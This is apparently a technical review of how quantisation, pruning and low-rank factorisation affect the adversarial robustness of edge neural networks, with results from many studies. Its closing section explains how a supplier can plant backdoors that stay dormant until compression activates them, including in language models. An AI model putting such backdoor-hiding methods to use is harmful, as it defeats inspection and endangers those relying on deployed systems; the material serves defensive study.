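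With a penalty of β = 0.001, the quantised networks kept 49.8 to 51.8% accuracy under FGSM attack, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary full-precision network. A full-precision network with the same penalty reached 49.1%, so the penalty accounted for nearly 10 points of the gain and quantisation for less than 3.

Stronger attacks removed most of the benefit. Under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, the defended network kept 4% accuracy, compared with 1% for the ordinary one. On PGD examples generated with a separate network, it did worse than the ordinary one, at 50% compared with 64%. Adding the method to adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, was more useful and raised accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50%. Both techniques change only the training, so neither adds calculations on the device.

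### Apparent robustness at 8 bits

Commercial chips mostly use 8 bits, and the main difficulty at this precision is measuring the security cost. Costa and Pinto attacked 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a CIFAR-10 network with the Square Attack, which needs no gradients. It changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help fool the network. Under attack, the 32-bit network's accuracy was 6.1% and the 8-bit network's was 82.3%. But the 8-bit network's accuracy fell to 29.9% when it was tested on the images made to attack the 32-bit network.

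The attack failed because most of its small trial changes did not affect the 8-bit network's output. In the estimated gradients, 70% of entries were zero at 32 bits and 88% were zero at 8 bits. A gradient-free attack is therefore not enough to check a quantised network for masking, and an assessor should always add a transfer attack from the full-precision version.

Costa and Pinto also argue that lower precision makes networks harder to fool by moving pictures further from the decision boundary, where the label changes. They cite another gradient-free attack, which needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.38 at 8 bits and only 0.19 at 32 bits. But such an attack finds only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, and it too can stall when the network's output changes in steps. The transferred pictures had an average ℓ2 change of about 0.65 and fooled the 8-bit network most of the time, which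 suggests that the boundary was much closer than 1.38.

Huckelberry and colleagues later attacked the same kinds of network without access to their weights. They fed 50,000 pictures to the 8-bit network, trained a copy on its outputs and ran PGD on the copy. The copy matched the original on only five pictures in six, but adversarial examples with a perturbation limit of 8/255 still cut the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. On the slowest of three boards, collecting the outputs would take 3.4 hours, compared with 67.8 hours for the fastest version of the Square Attack.

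The same attack cut the full-precision network's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, within 2.2 points of the 8-bit network's accuracy under attack. This suggests that the two networks were about equally easy to fool and that the earlier direct attacks had worked badly at 8 bits, although the paper describes the weakness as specific to quantised hardware. The person-detection network was more resistant, and its accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 73.4%. In both cases the attacker replaced the sensor's signal with digital images, which is easier than fooling a camera through its lens.

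### The same comparison on brain signals

*AERIAL*, by Rehman and Shafique, is useful because it varied only the compression and kept the data, networks and attacks the same. Its networks use electroencephalography (EEG), recordings of electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp, to tell which of four movements a person is imagining. The data came from nine people, each with 22 electrodes and separate sessions for training and testing. The study trained each network from three random seeds and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD from five starting points. In the results below, the attack could change each value of the standardised signal by at most 0.005 (the ℓ∞ limit), which is not comparable with a limit on pixels.

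| Version | EEGNet, clean | EEGNet, attacked | ShallowConvNet, clean | ShallowConvNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 57.39% | 22.83% | 57.73% | 42.39% |
| 8-bit, post-training | 57.42% | 22.57% | 57.60% | 42.08% |
| 8-bit, quantisation-aware | 57.45% | 22.52% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 57.47% | 23.06% | – | – |
| 50% of weights pruned | 58.38% | 23.60% | 57.47% | 42.12% |
| 70% of weights pruned | 25.96% | 24.01% | – | – |

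Using 8-bit precision lowered robust accuracy by about 0.3 points in all three comparisons, and every version of EEGNet scored between 22 and 24% under attack. The 70% pruned version had the highest robust accuracy only because its accuracy before the attack was already close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four movements.

The versions did differ in how well attacks transferred between them. The study measured this with transfer efficiency:

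(clean accuracy − accuracy under transfer) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

A ratio of 1 means that an adversarial example made for another network does as much damage as one made for the target. For the 8-bit EEGNet, the ratio is (57.42 − 22.78)/(57.42 − 22.57) = 0.994 after post-training quantisation and 0.995 after quantisation-aware training. Examples transferred less well between the 32-bit network and the half-pruned one, with a ratio of 0.963 from 32-bit to half-pruned and 0.928 in the other direction. With ShallowConvNet, pruning lowered the ratio to about 0.90 in both directions, while 8-bit precision left it at 0.979 or above. The drop from pruning appeared in all nine people.

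The input gradients fit this pattern. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, was 0.998 between the 32-bit and 8-bit versions of EEGNet and 0.921 between the 32-bit and half-pruned versions. Among individual people, though, gradient similarity did not consistently predict transfer, so the study does not identify it as the cause.

Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these results. Adversarial examples generated on the 32-bit EEGNet reduced the accuracy of the two 8-bit versions to 22.8% and 22.7%, almost exactly the same as under direct attack. In a pilot, robust accuracy was also the same with 10, 20 and 50 steps of PGD.

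These results come from simulated 8-bit arithmetic, so the study also ran the networks from one seed on the Jetson. For EEGNet, the device and the simulation agreed on 97.4% of clean signals and 97.8% of attacked ones. For ShallowConvNet, they agreed on about 95% of each. Overall accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in every case because most disagreements cancelled out. Some layers on the device ran at 32 bits, so the check does not cover a purely integer chip. The study also did not test attacks through the electrodes.

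### Larger models

Results for larger vision models are less reassuring than the 8-bit averages. Guesmi attacked ResNet-34, an ImageNet network, at several precisions. The 2-bit and 4-bit versions resisted small pixel changes better than the 32-bit version, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the attack was allowed larger changes.

Visible patches still worked on quantised models, though less often. A patch made for the 32-bit ResNet-34 succeeded 99% of the time on that model, 64% on the 4-bit version and 56% on the 2-bit version. For two vision transformers, Swin-S and DeiT-B, the success rate fell from above 90% to between 61% and 65% after conversion to 8 bits. An attacker who prepared the patch on the quantised version could probably do better.

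Guesmi also compared quantisation-aware training with post-training quantisation. Under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.03, the network with quantisation-aware training kept 52.6% accuracy, against 8.3% with post-training quantisation and 3.2% at full precision. None of the three was trained on adversarial examples, so the 52.6% looks like gradient masking. A network that was trained on them lost less than 4 percentage points under the same attack, which also suggests that the attack was weak. These figures are not a good reason to choose quantisation-aware training for security.

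Tests of altered prompts on language models small enough to run on a device have had mixed results. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) studied models that write code. In one example, capitalising the "p" in "python" and adding the word "the" made the original models fail, while their quantised versions still gave correct code. The proposed explanation is that rounding acts like noise and makes a model less reliant on fragile details. But a fair measure of the security cost would need prompts chosen specifically to attack the quantised model, since different small edits might make it fail.

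### Switching precision at random

A designer can also use more than one precision. In *2-in-1 Accelerator*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained a network to work at any precision from 4 to 16 bits and had the chip pick one at random for each input. An attacker then has to prepare an image without knowing which version of the network will process it. Each training step also picks a precision at random, creates adversarial examples at that precision and adjusts the shared weights. The network keeps separate normalisation statistics for each precision, which makes the versions differ more.

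On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, an adversarially trained full-precision network kept 51.2% accuracy under PGD. Randomly switching precision raised this to 65.2% when the attacker also chose a precision at random, but only to 60.1% when the attacker averaged the outputs of all the precisions and attacked the average. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, accuracy was 54.6% with switching and 47.2% without. The gain from switching therefore falls from 14 points to 9 under averaging and 7.4 under AutoAttack.

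Even an attack on the average of the classifiers can be too weak. Suppose a chip picks one of two simple classifiers at random, with equal probability. The first makes a mistake if the attacker moves the input more than 0.9 to the left, and the second if the attacker moves it more than 0.9 down. The attacker can move the input a total ℓ2 distance of at most 1. An attack on the average moves it diagonally, 0.71 left and 0.71 down, and fools neither classifier, so measured accuracy is 100%. Moving the full distance left would have fooled the first classifier and cut accuracy to 50%.

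Dbouk and Shanbhag proved in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) that attacks on the average have this flaw. Their alternative works through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change if it does not raise average accuracy. Random pairs of networks that had seemed about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network were less robust than it under this attack. They tested separate networks rather than one network at several precisions, so it is unclear how much of the 7.4 points would remain under the same attack. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives the conditions under which random choice does help.

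The defence also depends on adversarial examples transferring poorly between precisions, and how well they transfer varies with the attack. Costa and Pinto tried DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools a network. The 8-bit network was still 78.4% accurate on DeepFool examples made for the 32-bit network, whereas PGD examples in *AERIAL* transferred almost perfectly. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) reports that examples transfer better across bit widths when the attacker accounts for quantisation while making them. Guesmi found a related random-precision defence weak against adversarial patches.

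A camera gives the attacker a new chance with every frame. If a printed pattern fools the network at 30% of the precisions, and the camera picks a precision at random for each frame, the pattern has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten frames. The system should combine the labels from several frames before it acts.

Randomness can instead be introduced through rounding. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that randomly rounds each pixel up or down for networks that compute with brief pulses. The rounding preserves each pixel's value on average, so the expected difference between a clean and an attacked picture equals the attacker's original change, however few levels the designer uses. But fewer levels change how the difference is spread across the picture and tend to make it less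 noticeable. The paper suggests that this may weaken the attacker's change, which would partly explain the improved robustness in its experiments.

Switching precision requires considerable extra hardware. A flexible multiplier needs additional circuits to shift and add partial products, and Fu and colleagues found that these took up 61 and 67% of the arithmetic unit's area in two earlier types of design. Their own design reduced the share to about 40%. In simulations of a 28-nanometre chip, it was 1.25 to 7.58 times as energy-efficient as two earlier flexible accelerators, but this doesn't show how it compares with a fixed 8-bit chip. A switching device has to store its weights at 16 bits, which takes twice as much memory as storing them at 8. If every precision from 4 to 16 bits is equally likely, the average is 10 bits, so the device also does more work per inference than a fixed 8-bit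 chip. Limiting the range to 4 to 8 bits lowers the average to 6 but gives up some robustness. The chip can make this change while running, for example when the battery is low.

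## Removing weights by pruning and low-rank factorisation

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. A designer can also reduce the number of weights by pruning the network or factorising its weight matrices. The savings depend on the chip, and the loss of security depends on which weights are removed and how the network is trained.

### What each method saves

Take a fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. It has a million weights, which fill 1 MB at 8 bits each.

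Unstructured pruning, which sets individual weights to zero, saves arithmetic only on hardware that skips the zeros. Skipping them can leak information, as a later section explains. Pruning can also save memory on any chip that can unpack a compressed format. With one extra bit per position to mark the surviving weights, the layer takes 0.625 MB after 50% pruning and 0.225 MB after 90%.

Structured pruning that removes half the neurons from every layer reduces a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs to 500 of each. The smaller layer has only a quarter of the original weights and needs only a quarter of the multiplications on any chip. A figure such as "50% pruned" therefore means little unless the manufacturer specifies what the 50% refers to.

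Low-rank factorisation replaces the weight matrix *W* with a product of three smaller matrices, *U* × *S* × *V*ᵀ. For an *n* × *n* layer, *U* and *V* are *n* × *r* and *S* is *r* × *r*, where *r* is the rank. The layer needs 2*nr* + *r*² multiplications instead of *n*². With *n* = 1,000 and *r* = 50, that is 102,500 multiplications, about a tenth of the original million. The saving disappears once *r* exceeds about 41% of *n*. The smaller matrices have no scattered zeros, so ordinary hardware runs them efficiently.

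### Why a compressible layer can be easier to attack

A weight matrix stretches changes to its input in some directions and shrinks them in others. Its singular values are the scaling factors along a set of perpendicular input directions. The largest singular value, the spectral norm ‖*W*‖₂, is the maximum factor by which the layer can multiply the ℓ2 norm of a change.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, relate this stretching to how easily a layer can be compressed. They call a list of numbers *θ* (*q*, *k*, *ε*)-compressible if

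‖*θ* − *θ*ₖ‖ / ‖*θ*‖ ≤ *ε*

where *θ*ₖ keeps the *k* largest numbers and replaces the rest with zeros. Both sizes use the ℓ*q* norm, which for *q* = 1 is the sum of the absolute values. Keeping two numbers from (10, 2, 1, 1) loses 2/14 of the total, or 14%, and so does keeping two from (6, 6, 1, 1). A second quantity, the spread *β*, separates these cases. The *k*-th largest number equals (1 − *β*) times the largest, so *β* is 0.8 for the first list and 0 for the second.

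The list can hold the total size of each neuron's weights, in which case compressibility means that most neurons are dispensable. It can also hold the singular values, in which case the layer is close to low-rank. For singular values, with *q* = 1 and equality in the definition, the paper's Theorem 3.1 states that

‖*W*‖₂ ≤ (1 − *ε*)/(1 − *β*) × (√*h*/*k*) × ‖*W*‖F

Here *h* is the number of rows and columns, *k* is the number of dominant singular values, *ε* is the other singular values' share of the total, and *β* is the spread among the dominant ones. The Frobenius norm ‖*W*‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or equivalently of the squared singular values.

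Suppose a 100 × 100 matrix has a Frobenius norm of 10. If its 100 singular values are equal, each must be 1, because √(100 × 1²) = 10, and the layer multiplies the size of a perturbation by at most 1. If only 4 singular values are non-zero and they are equal, each must be 5, because √(4 × 5²) = 10. An attacker who finds one of those four directions can use it to make a perturbation grow to five times its size in a single layer.

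For the second matrix, the theorem gives an upper bound of (√100/4) × 10 = 25, five times the true value. A high upper bound does not prove that the layer stretches any input that far. The paper's appendix also gives a lower bound, √((1 − *hε*²)/*k*) × ‖*W*‖F, which here equals the true value of 5. Concentrating a fixed Frobenius norm in a few singular values therefore forces a single layer to become more sensitive.

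Neither bound proves that a whole network is easy to fool. If the first layer stretches a change into a direction that the second layer ignores, the change disappears. The theory corrects for how well neighbouring layers line up, and this correction showed no consistent trend as compressibility rose. In a test on handwritten digits, the bound for the whole network was about ten times the measured increase in loss under attack, but the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.947.

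### Experiments on compressible networks

Barsbey and colleagues first tested the mechanism in a digit-recognition network with one hidden layer of 400 units. They penalised the sum of the singular values (nuclear norm regularisation) and rescaled the weights at every step to keep the Frobenius norm constant. A stronger penalty let them discard more singular values without harming clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack fell sharply. The adversarial changes also aligned more closely with the dominant directions.

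Attackers can find these directions without the weights. On one CIFAR-10 image, PGD, which uses gradients, settled on a dominant direction within six steps. A gradient-free attack that saw only the network's output scores also found the vulnerable directions, after about 200 steps.

Nuclear norm regularisation takes a lot of computation in large networks, so the team used low-rank factorisation for those. They made neurons and filters prunable with group lasso, a penalty that pushes whole rows of weights towards zero. Most of the comparisons are between unpruned networks, which separates the effect of compressibility from the damage caused by pruning. The team usually attacked the networks with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The perturbation limits were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 for networks with full adversarial training. Most other networks were tested at a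 quarter of those limits, because they would otherwise have scored close to zero.

Robust accuracy fell with compressibility in fully connected networks, ResNet18, VGG16 and a wide ResNet, and on photographs of objects as well as house numbers. The results for Swin, a vision transformer that the team fine-tuned on house numbers with group lasso, show how easily a designer could miss the effect:

| Penalty strength | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
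|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The strongest penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points and had a security cost of 30.1. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on captioned photographs. Many products reuse such models, and a manufacturer who fine-tunes one to make it prunable could introduce the weakness without noticing.

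Adversarial training raised robust accuracy at every level of compressibility, but the more compressible networks still did worse. The weakness also carried over in transfer learning. The team trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-100, froze all but the final layer, and replaced that layer with one trained for CIFAR-10. The networks with more compressible frozen layers were easier to fool on the new task.

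Compressibility also made networks more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which the same alteration fools the network on many pictures. An attacker targeting a gate camera could prepare the alteration once and use it on everyone who passes. As a comparison, the team increased the Frobenius norm without making the network more compressible. Attacks tailored to each picture became more effective, but universal ones did not, which supports the idea that compressibility creates a few directions in which the network is weak for every input.

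The last experiments removed filters from two adversarially trained ResNet18 networks, one trained with group lasso and one without. Before pruning, the network without group lasso was more accurate on both clean and attacked images, but its accuracy fell quickly as filters were removed. The group lasso network held up considerably better, but it didn't match the other network's unpruned performance at any pruning ratio. Fine-tuning after pruning didn't solve the problem, because robust accuracy then fell much faster than clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning was adversarial.

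Two remedies improved both clean and robust accuracy after pruning. The first sets how many filters to prune from each layer so that every layer loses the same fraction *ε* of its total filter size, instead of the same percentage of its filters. This removes many filters from concentrated layers and few from layers in which most filters matter. The second adds a training penalty on differences in size among the largest 5% of filters in each layer, which lowers the spread *β* without making the layer less compressible. Barsbey and colleagues doubt that any such measure can fully prevent the loss of security. Penalising alignment between neighbouring layers also helped, but this penalty is harder to compute.

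### Studies in which pruning helps

The opposite result also has a proof. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) studied networks that control simulated robots while an attacker alters the robots' sensor readings. They derived a limit on how much reward the attacker can take away. The limit is proportional to a product with one factor per layer, and each factor is the smaller of two measures of the layer's weights, one of which is the Frobenius norm. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase either measure, so pruning cannot raise the limit.

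A two-by-two example shows why this is weaker than the title suggests. Suppose a layer has inputs *a* and *b* and calculates *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. It stretches every change in the input by √2, or about 1.41. Removing the weight of −1 leaves *a* + *b* and *a*. The Frobenius norm, which is the layer's factor in the bound, falls from 2 to 1.73, so the guarantee improves. But the most the layer can stretch a change rises to 1.62, because changes in *a* and *b* that add together in the first output no longer cancel in the second.

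In experiments on three simulated walking and running tasks, moderate pruning raised certified robustness by up to 25% while the robots kept at least 95% of their normal performance. Pedley and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only fixed weights, because further training can make the surviving weights larger.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* that the benefit depends on the degree of pruning. Moderate sparsity lowers a bound on how fast the network's output can change. Extreme sparsity can zero out whole rows or columns of a weight matrix and make it ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest singular value is many times its smallest. An ill-conditioned layer can amplify an attacker's change while shrinking much of the original image. Penalising the ratio of these singular values during adversarial training improved robustness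 at high pruning ratios.

The earlier 100 × 100 matrix shows that both effects can occur at once. Discarding 96 of its 100 equal singular values cuts the Frobenius norm from 10 to 2 but leaves the largest stretch at 1, so the layer is no more sensitive in absolute terms. However, an input in a random direction now typically keeps only a fifth of its length, so a change along one of the surviving directions is five times as strong relative to the rest of the signal. If retraining brings the Frobenius norm back to 10, the largest stretch rises to 5. The damage should be smaller in practice, because real pictures do not lie in random directions and a network can learn to put their useful content in the directions that remain.

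Measurements from one low-rank network fit this account. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, 2025) compares the singular values of one VGG16 layer before and after factorisation. They ranged from 0.94 to 1.86 in the ordinary network, a ratio of 2.0, and from 0.82 to 2.78 in the low-rank network, a ratio of 3.4. Under a single-step attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.3, the ordinary network kept 55.0% accuracy and the low-rank network kept 43.4%, which is 11.6 points lower.

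Their repair resembles the penalty in *Defensive Quantization*, but it pushes the singular values towards one another instead of towards 1. It acts only on the small matrix *S*, so it adds little work during training and none on the device. With about 95% of the weights removed and a limit of 0.1, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 72.4% to 78.7% and clean accuracy from 93.9% to 94.6%. The attack used a single step, and PGD would probably lower accuracy further.

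### Pruning with attacks in mind

Adversarial pruning is meant to shrink a network without weakening its security. It typically uses adversarial examples to find and remove the weights that matter least to accuracy under attack, rather than the smallest weights, or it prunes during adversarial training. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) found 26 such methods, only 9 of which had been tested with AutoAttack. They retested the 11 with usable code on two network types and two datasets, using AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

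Some of the original robustness figures were too high. At a pruning ratio of 90%, the TwinRep method had a published accuracy of 49.3% under PGD, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.9%.

The results below are robust accuracies for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Each method started from an adversarially trained network. The pruning in the last row removed the smallest weights, with a quick calculation called LAMP determining how much to prune from each layer.

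| Method | Unpruned | 90% of weights, unstructured | 99% of weights, unstructured | 50%, structured | 90%, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.5% | 42.7% | 41.6% |
| RADMM | 44.4% | 43.7% | 37.2% | 42.7% | 37.3% |
| PwoA | 49.5% | 45.4% | 29.0% | 44.8% | 28.6% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 38.8% | – | – |
| Smallest weights, with LAMP | – | 42.2% | 37.0% | – | – |

The simple method beat three of the ten unstructured adversarial methods at 90% and five of them at 99%. Barsbey and colleagues read the benchmark as evidence that adversarial pruning brings only marginal benefits, which is fair for many of the methods but understates the best. At 90%, the leading method, FlyingBird, reached 46.5%, 4.3 points more than the simple method. At 99%, HARP led the simple method by 8.5 points.

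Both leading methods set how much to prune from each layer, and Piras and colleagues suggest that this explains the methods' success. LAMP does the same with little computation. Without it, removing the smallest weights left robust accuracy at only 39.7% when 90% of weights were removed and 30.0% when 99% were. A designer could therefore get much of the benefit by adding LAMP to an existing pruning tool.

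HARP also had smaller stretching factors than a uniform pruning method, although it was not designed to control them. Barsbey and colleagues found the same in a second method, which restructures filters without adversarial training. Some adversarial pruning may therefore work by preventing the concentration that is harmful under their theory.

### Why the studies disagree

*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) attributes the contradictory findings to differences in what researchers prune, when they prune it, how they choose which weights to remove, and whether the network was adversarially trained. It also combines pruning with hardware faults, which a later section covers.

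The type of pruning matters because structured methods encourage a network to rely on a few strong neurons or directions, which unstructured pruning need not do. Barsbey and colleagues found that penalising individual weights as well as whole neurons offset the harm to robustness under ℓ∞ attacks, but the added penalty did not help low-rank networks under ℓ2 attacks.

The degree of pruning determines which effect is larger. Weak group lasso slightly raised the robustness of ResNet18 at first because it shrank the weights before concentrating them much. Stronger group lasso reversed the gain. In Rehman and Shafique's brain-signal networks, removing half the weights changed robust accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is consistent with the two effects roughly cancelling at moderate sparsity.

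The effect of pruning on robustness depends partly on training, which determines how much robustness there is to lose. A vision transformer without adversarial training kept 11.1% accuracy against perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 and none at 8/255, so pruning could hardly have lowered the second figure. An adversarially trained network has a more complicated decision boundary, which is harder to preserve with fewer weights.

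Some of the optimism about pruning also comes from testing with weak attacks. Piras and colleagues note that one study found structured pruning improved robustness without adversarial training, but relied on the single-step FGSM attack. Such a result needs to pass the checks for gradient masking before anyone treats it as a reason to prune.

### Training for certified robustness after pruning

A better attack could further lower the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack, but not certified accuracy, which counts only the images that a program has proved the model will classify correctly after any change within the limit.

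One way to obtain such a proof is to pass intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3. A neuron that doubles the first and subtracts the second gives a result between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for "person" at the last layer is above the highest possible score for every other label, the label is safe. The intervals widen from layer to layer, so the method often fails to prove a label safe even when it is. Certified training adjusts the weights to keep the intervals narrow.

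Ordinary certified training trains only the full network. CACTUS, the method Xu and Singh (2025) present in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, trains pruned versions alongside it. For each batch of images, CACTUS prunes a copy of the network by a random amount between 25% and 75%, averages the losses of the full and pruned networks, and updates the weights they share. A separate version for quantisation trains against the most harmful change to the weights within a small range meant to cover the rounding errors.

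The following figures are for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, with structured pruning and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. CACTUS builds on SABR, a certified training method.

| Pruned | SABR, clean | SABR, certified | CACTUS, clean | CACTUS, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.4% | 35.1% | 52.0% | 34.8% |
| 50% | 51.3% | 33.6% | 51.9% | 34.3% |
| 70% | 46.2% | 22.4% | 50.8% | 30.4% |

Preparing for compression lowered each kind of accuracy by only 0.4 points in the full network and preserved 8 points of certified accuracy at a pruning ratio of 70%. The advantage was much smaller for unstructured pruning, where CACTUS reached 32.5% and SABR 31.7% at the same ratio. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs. Another table in the paper lists the same SABR results under different pruning ratios, so the comparison needs repeating before a designer relies on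 it.

The larger loss of accuracy comes from certification itself. Even unpruned, the network mislabels nearly half of unaltered pictures, whereas the adversarially trained ResNet18 networks in the benchmark mislabel about a fifth. Accuracy is higher with a weaker guarantee. At a limit of 2/255, the unpruned CACTUS network had 78.3% clean and 61.9% certified accuracy. Heavy pruning also makes the method ineffective. At 8/255, certified accuracy fell to 22.3% with 90% of the weights removed and 8.5% with 99% removed, and clean accuracy at 99% was only 19.9%. Training took 416 minutes, compared with 296 for SABR, but the finished device does no extra work.

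The guarantee comes from a verification program, not from the training, and the manufacturer has to run that program on the exact pruned network that the device will use. Each proof covers one picture and one limit, so a certified accuracy of 30% on test pictures guarantees nothing about the next person at the gate. The proof also assumes that the chip performs the same arithmetic that the program analysed, and an approximate multiplier or a flipped bit would break that assumption.

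### Choosing a method at a given pruning ratio

The five-million-weight network from the previous section takes 5 MB at 8 bits, which is too large for a 4 MB weight memory. On a chip without support for sparse weights, removing slightly more than 20% of the weights by structured pruning would make the network fit. Pruning more would save arithmetic, but the chip would already have the largest saving, which comes from no longer fetching weights from DRAM. The designer should use the lowest pruning ratio that meets the energy target, choose how much to prune from each layer separately, and attack the network again after the final fine-tuning.

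If the target requires removing at least half the weights, the choice of chip affects security as well as energy. HARP, RADMM and PwoA each lost less robust accuracy with 90% unstructured pruning than with 50% structured pruning (4.1 points against 6.8 for HARP). Sparse hardware would therefore allow a smaller network with less loss of robust accuracy, provided that the circuits that skip the removed weights do not use up the energy saved. On ordinary hardware, the best structured method in the benchmark at 90% pruning was TwinRep, which kept 44.3% robust accuracy. A designer who cannot change the chip should therefore at least compare several pruning methods.

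For a device that needs certified robustness, the evidence supports pruning only up to about 70%, and the designer must also accept lower clean accuracy.

Combining moderate pruning with quantisation is often a better way to reach a given size. Shrinking a 20 MB network of 32-bit weights to 2.5 MB takes either 87.5% pruning alone or 8-bit quantisation with 50% pruning. Barsbey and colleagues consider such combinations the most promising route, and 8-bit rounding did little harm to the brain-signal networks, which supports their view. Certified networks need more care. When Xu and Singh trained a network for pruning only, converting it to 8 bits cut its certified accuracy from 34.8% to 21.6%. A network they trained for both kinds of compression started lower, at 31.9%, but kept 31.2% after 70% pruning and 27.5% after conversion to 8 bits.

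## Checking a model for backdoors that compression activates or hides

A manufacturer that buys a trained network usually receives the full-precision version, inspects it and then compresses it for the device, so the network that runs is not the one that passed inspection. A dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that stays dormant until the network is compressed. Compression can also make an ordinary backdoor harder to detect.

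### Hiding behaviour in the rounding

The earlier 8-bit example stored a weight of 0.3 as 43 × 0.007 = 0.301. Every weight between 0.2975 and 0.3045 rounds to the same 43, so the supplier's choice of weight within that range doesn't affect how the device behaves, but it may change the original network's behavior.

Suppose a neuron in a gate camera's neural network receives an input of 1 when someone wears a certain badge. The neuron multiplies the input by a weight and, if the result exceeds 0.3, pushes the network towards labelling the image "nothing". If the weight is 0.304, the original network has an ordinary backdoor that an inspector could trigger. If the weight is 0.298, the badge has no effect on the original network, but compression changes the weight to 0.301, which activates the backdoor.

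A real backdoor combines small shifts in many weights. At 4 bits, the scale in the same example is 0.127, so each weight can shift about 18 times as far without changing the converted network. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that networks which round to the same converted network can behave differently on the same input, so inspecting the original alone cannot show that the converted version is safe.

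### From image classifiers to commercial software

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, carried out one of several early studies of such backdoors, using image networks. The trigger was a small white square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture. They measured how often pictures with the square received the attacker's label:

| Network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
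| VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

About a tenth of the test pictures belong to the attacker's chosen class, so a clean network would probably assign around 10% of them to it. On unaltered pictures, the backdoored networks at full precision were at most 0.3 percentage points less accurate than clean ones. The VGG16 backdoor was inactive at 8 bits but active at 4, so a manufacturer who tests one precision and ships another could miss it.

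Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* that standard conversion software is enough to activate such a backdoor. They used TensorFlow Lite, which was already on more than 4 billion mobile devices, and a beta version of PyTorch Mobile. Across three networks and three image datasets, the trigger had no effect on the full-precision versions but made the 8-bit versions give the attacker's label almost 100% of the time. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the full-precision versions, and two of them also missed the active backdoor after conversion. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting the software would not solve the problem, because the cause is post-training quantisation in general.

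### Backdoors that low-rank compression activates

Low-rank factorisation discards the weaker directions of a weight matrix. A supplier can use those directions to cancel a backdoor in the original model, so compression activates it. For example, the correct label might lead the attacker's label by 2 points on a picture with the trigger. If the discarded directions contribute 3 points to that lead, the correct label trails by 1 point after compression.

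In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) trained image networks with backdoors that compression activates. Reducing the last layer of a CIFAR-10 VGG16 from rank 10 to rank 8 raised the backdoor's success rate from 10.1% to 96.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.1%. This reduction would save little energy, but it shows that the attack needs little compression.

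The attack was less stealthy in Phi-2, a language model. Its backdoor already worked 45.5% of the time at full rank and 86.0% of the time after compression. In a version activated by pruning, the backdoor's success rate rose from 32.0% to 99.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 64.5%, which a routine test would reveal.

Evans and Tanner also calculated how far the weights must move before an output can change. For one input and one layer, under certain conditions on the later layers, the smallest sufficient change is

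‖Δ*W*‖ = ‖required change in the layer's output‖ / ‖layer's input‖

If the layer's input is (3, 4), which has length 5, and its output must move by 1, the weights must move by at least 0.2. A looser bound covers changes to several layers at once. A label can change only if

‖Δ*θ*‖ ≥ *γ* / (√2 × *L*)

Here Δ*θ* is the total change in the weights, *γ* is the correct label's score minus the next-highest score, and *L* is an upper bound on how fast the scores can change as the weights change.

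For one picture given to a network with a pruning-activated backdoor, the lead was 2.55 and *L* was about 564, so the threshold was about 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights moved them by 0.0020, which is safe under the bound. The label changed at 17% pruning, which moved the weights by 0.0914, about 29 times the threshold.

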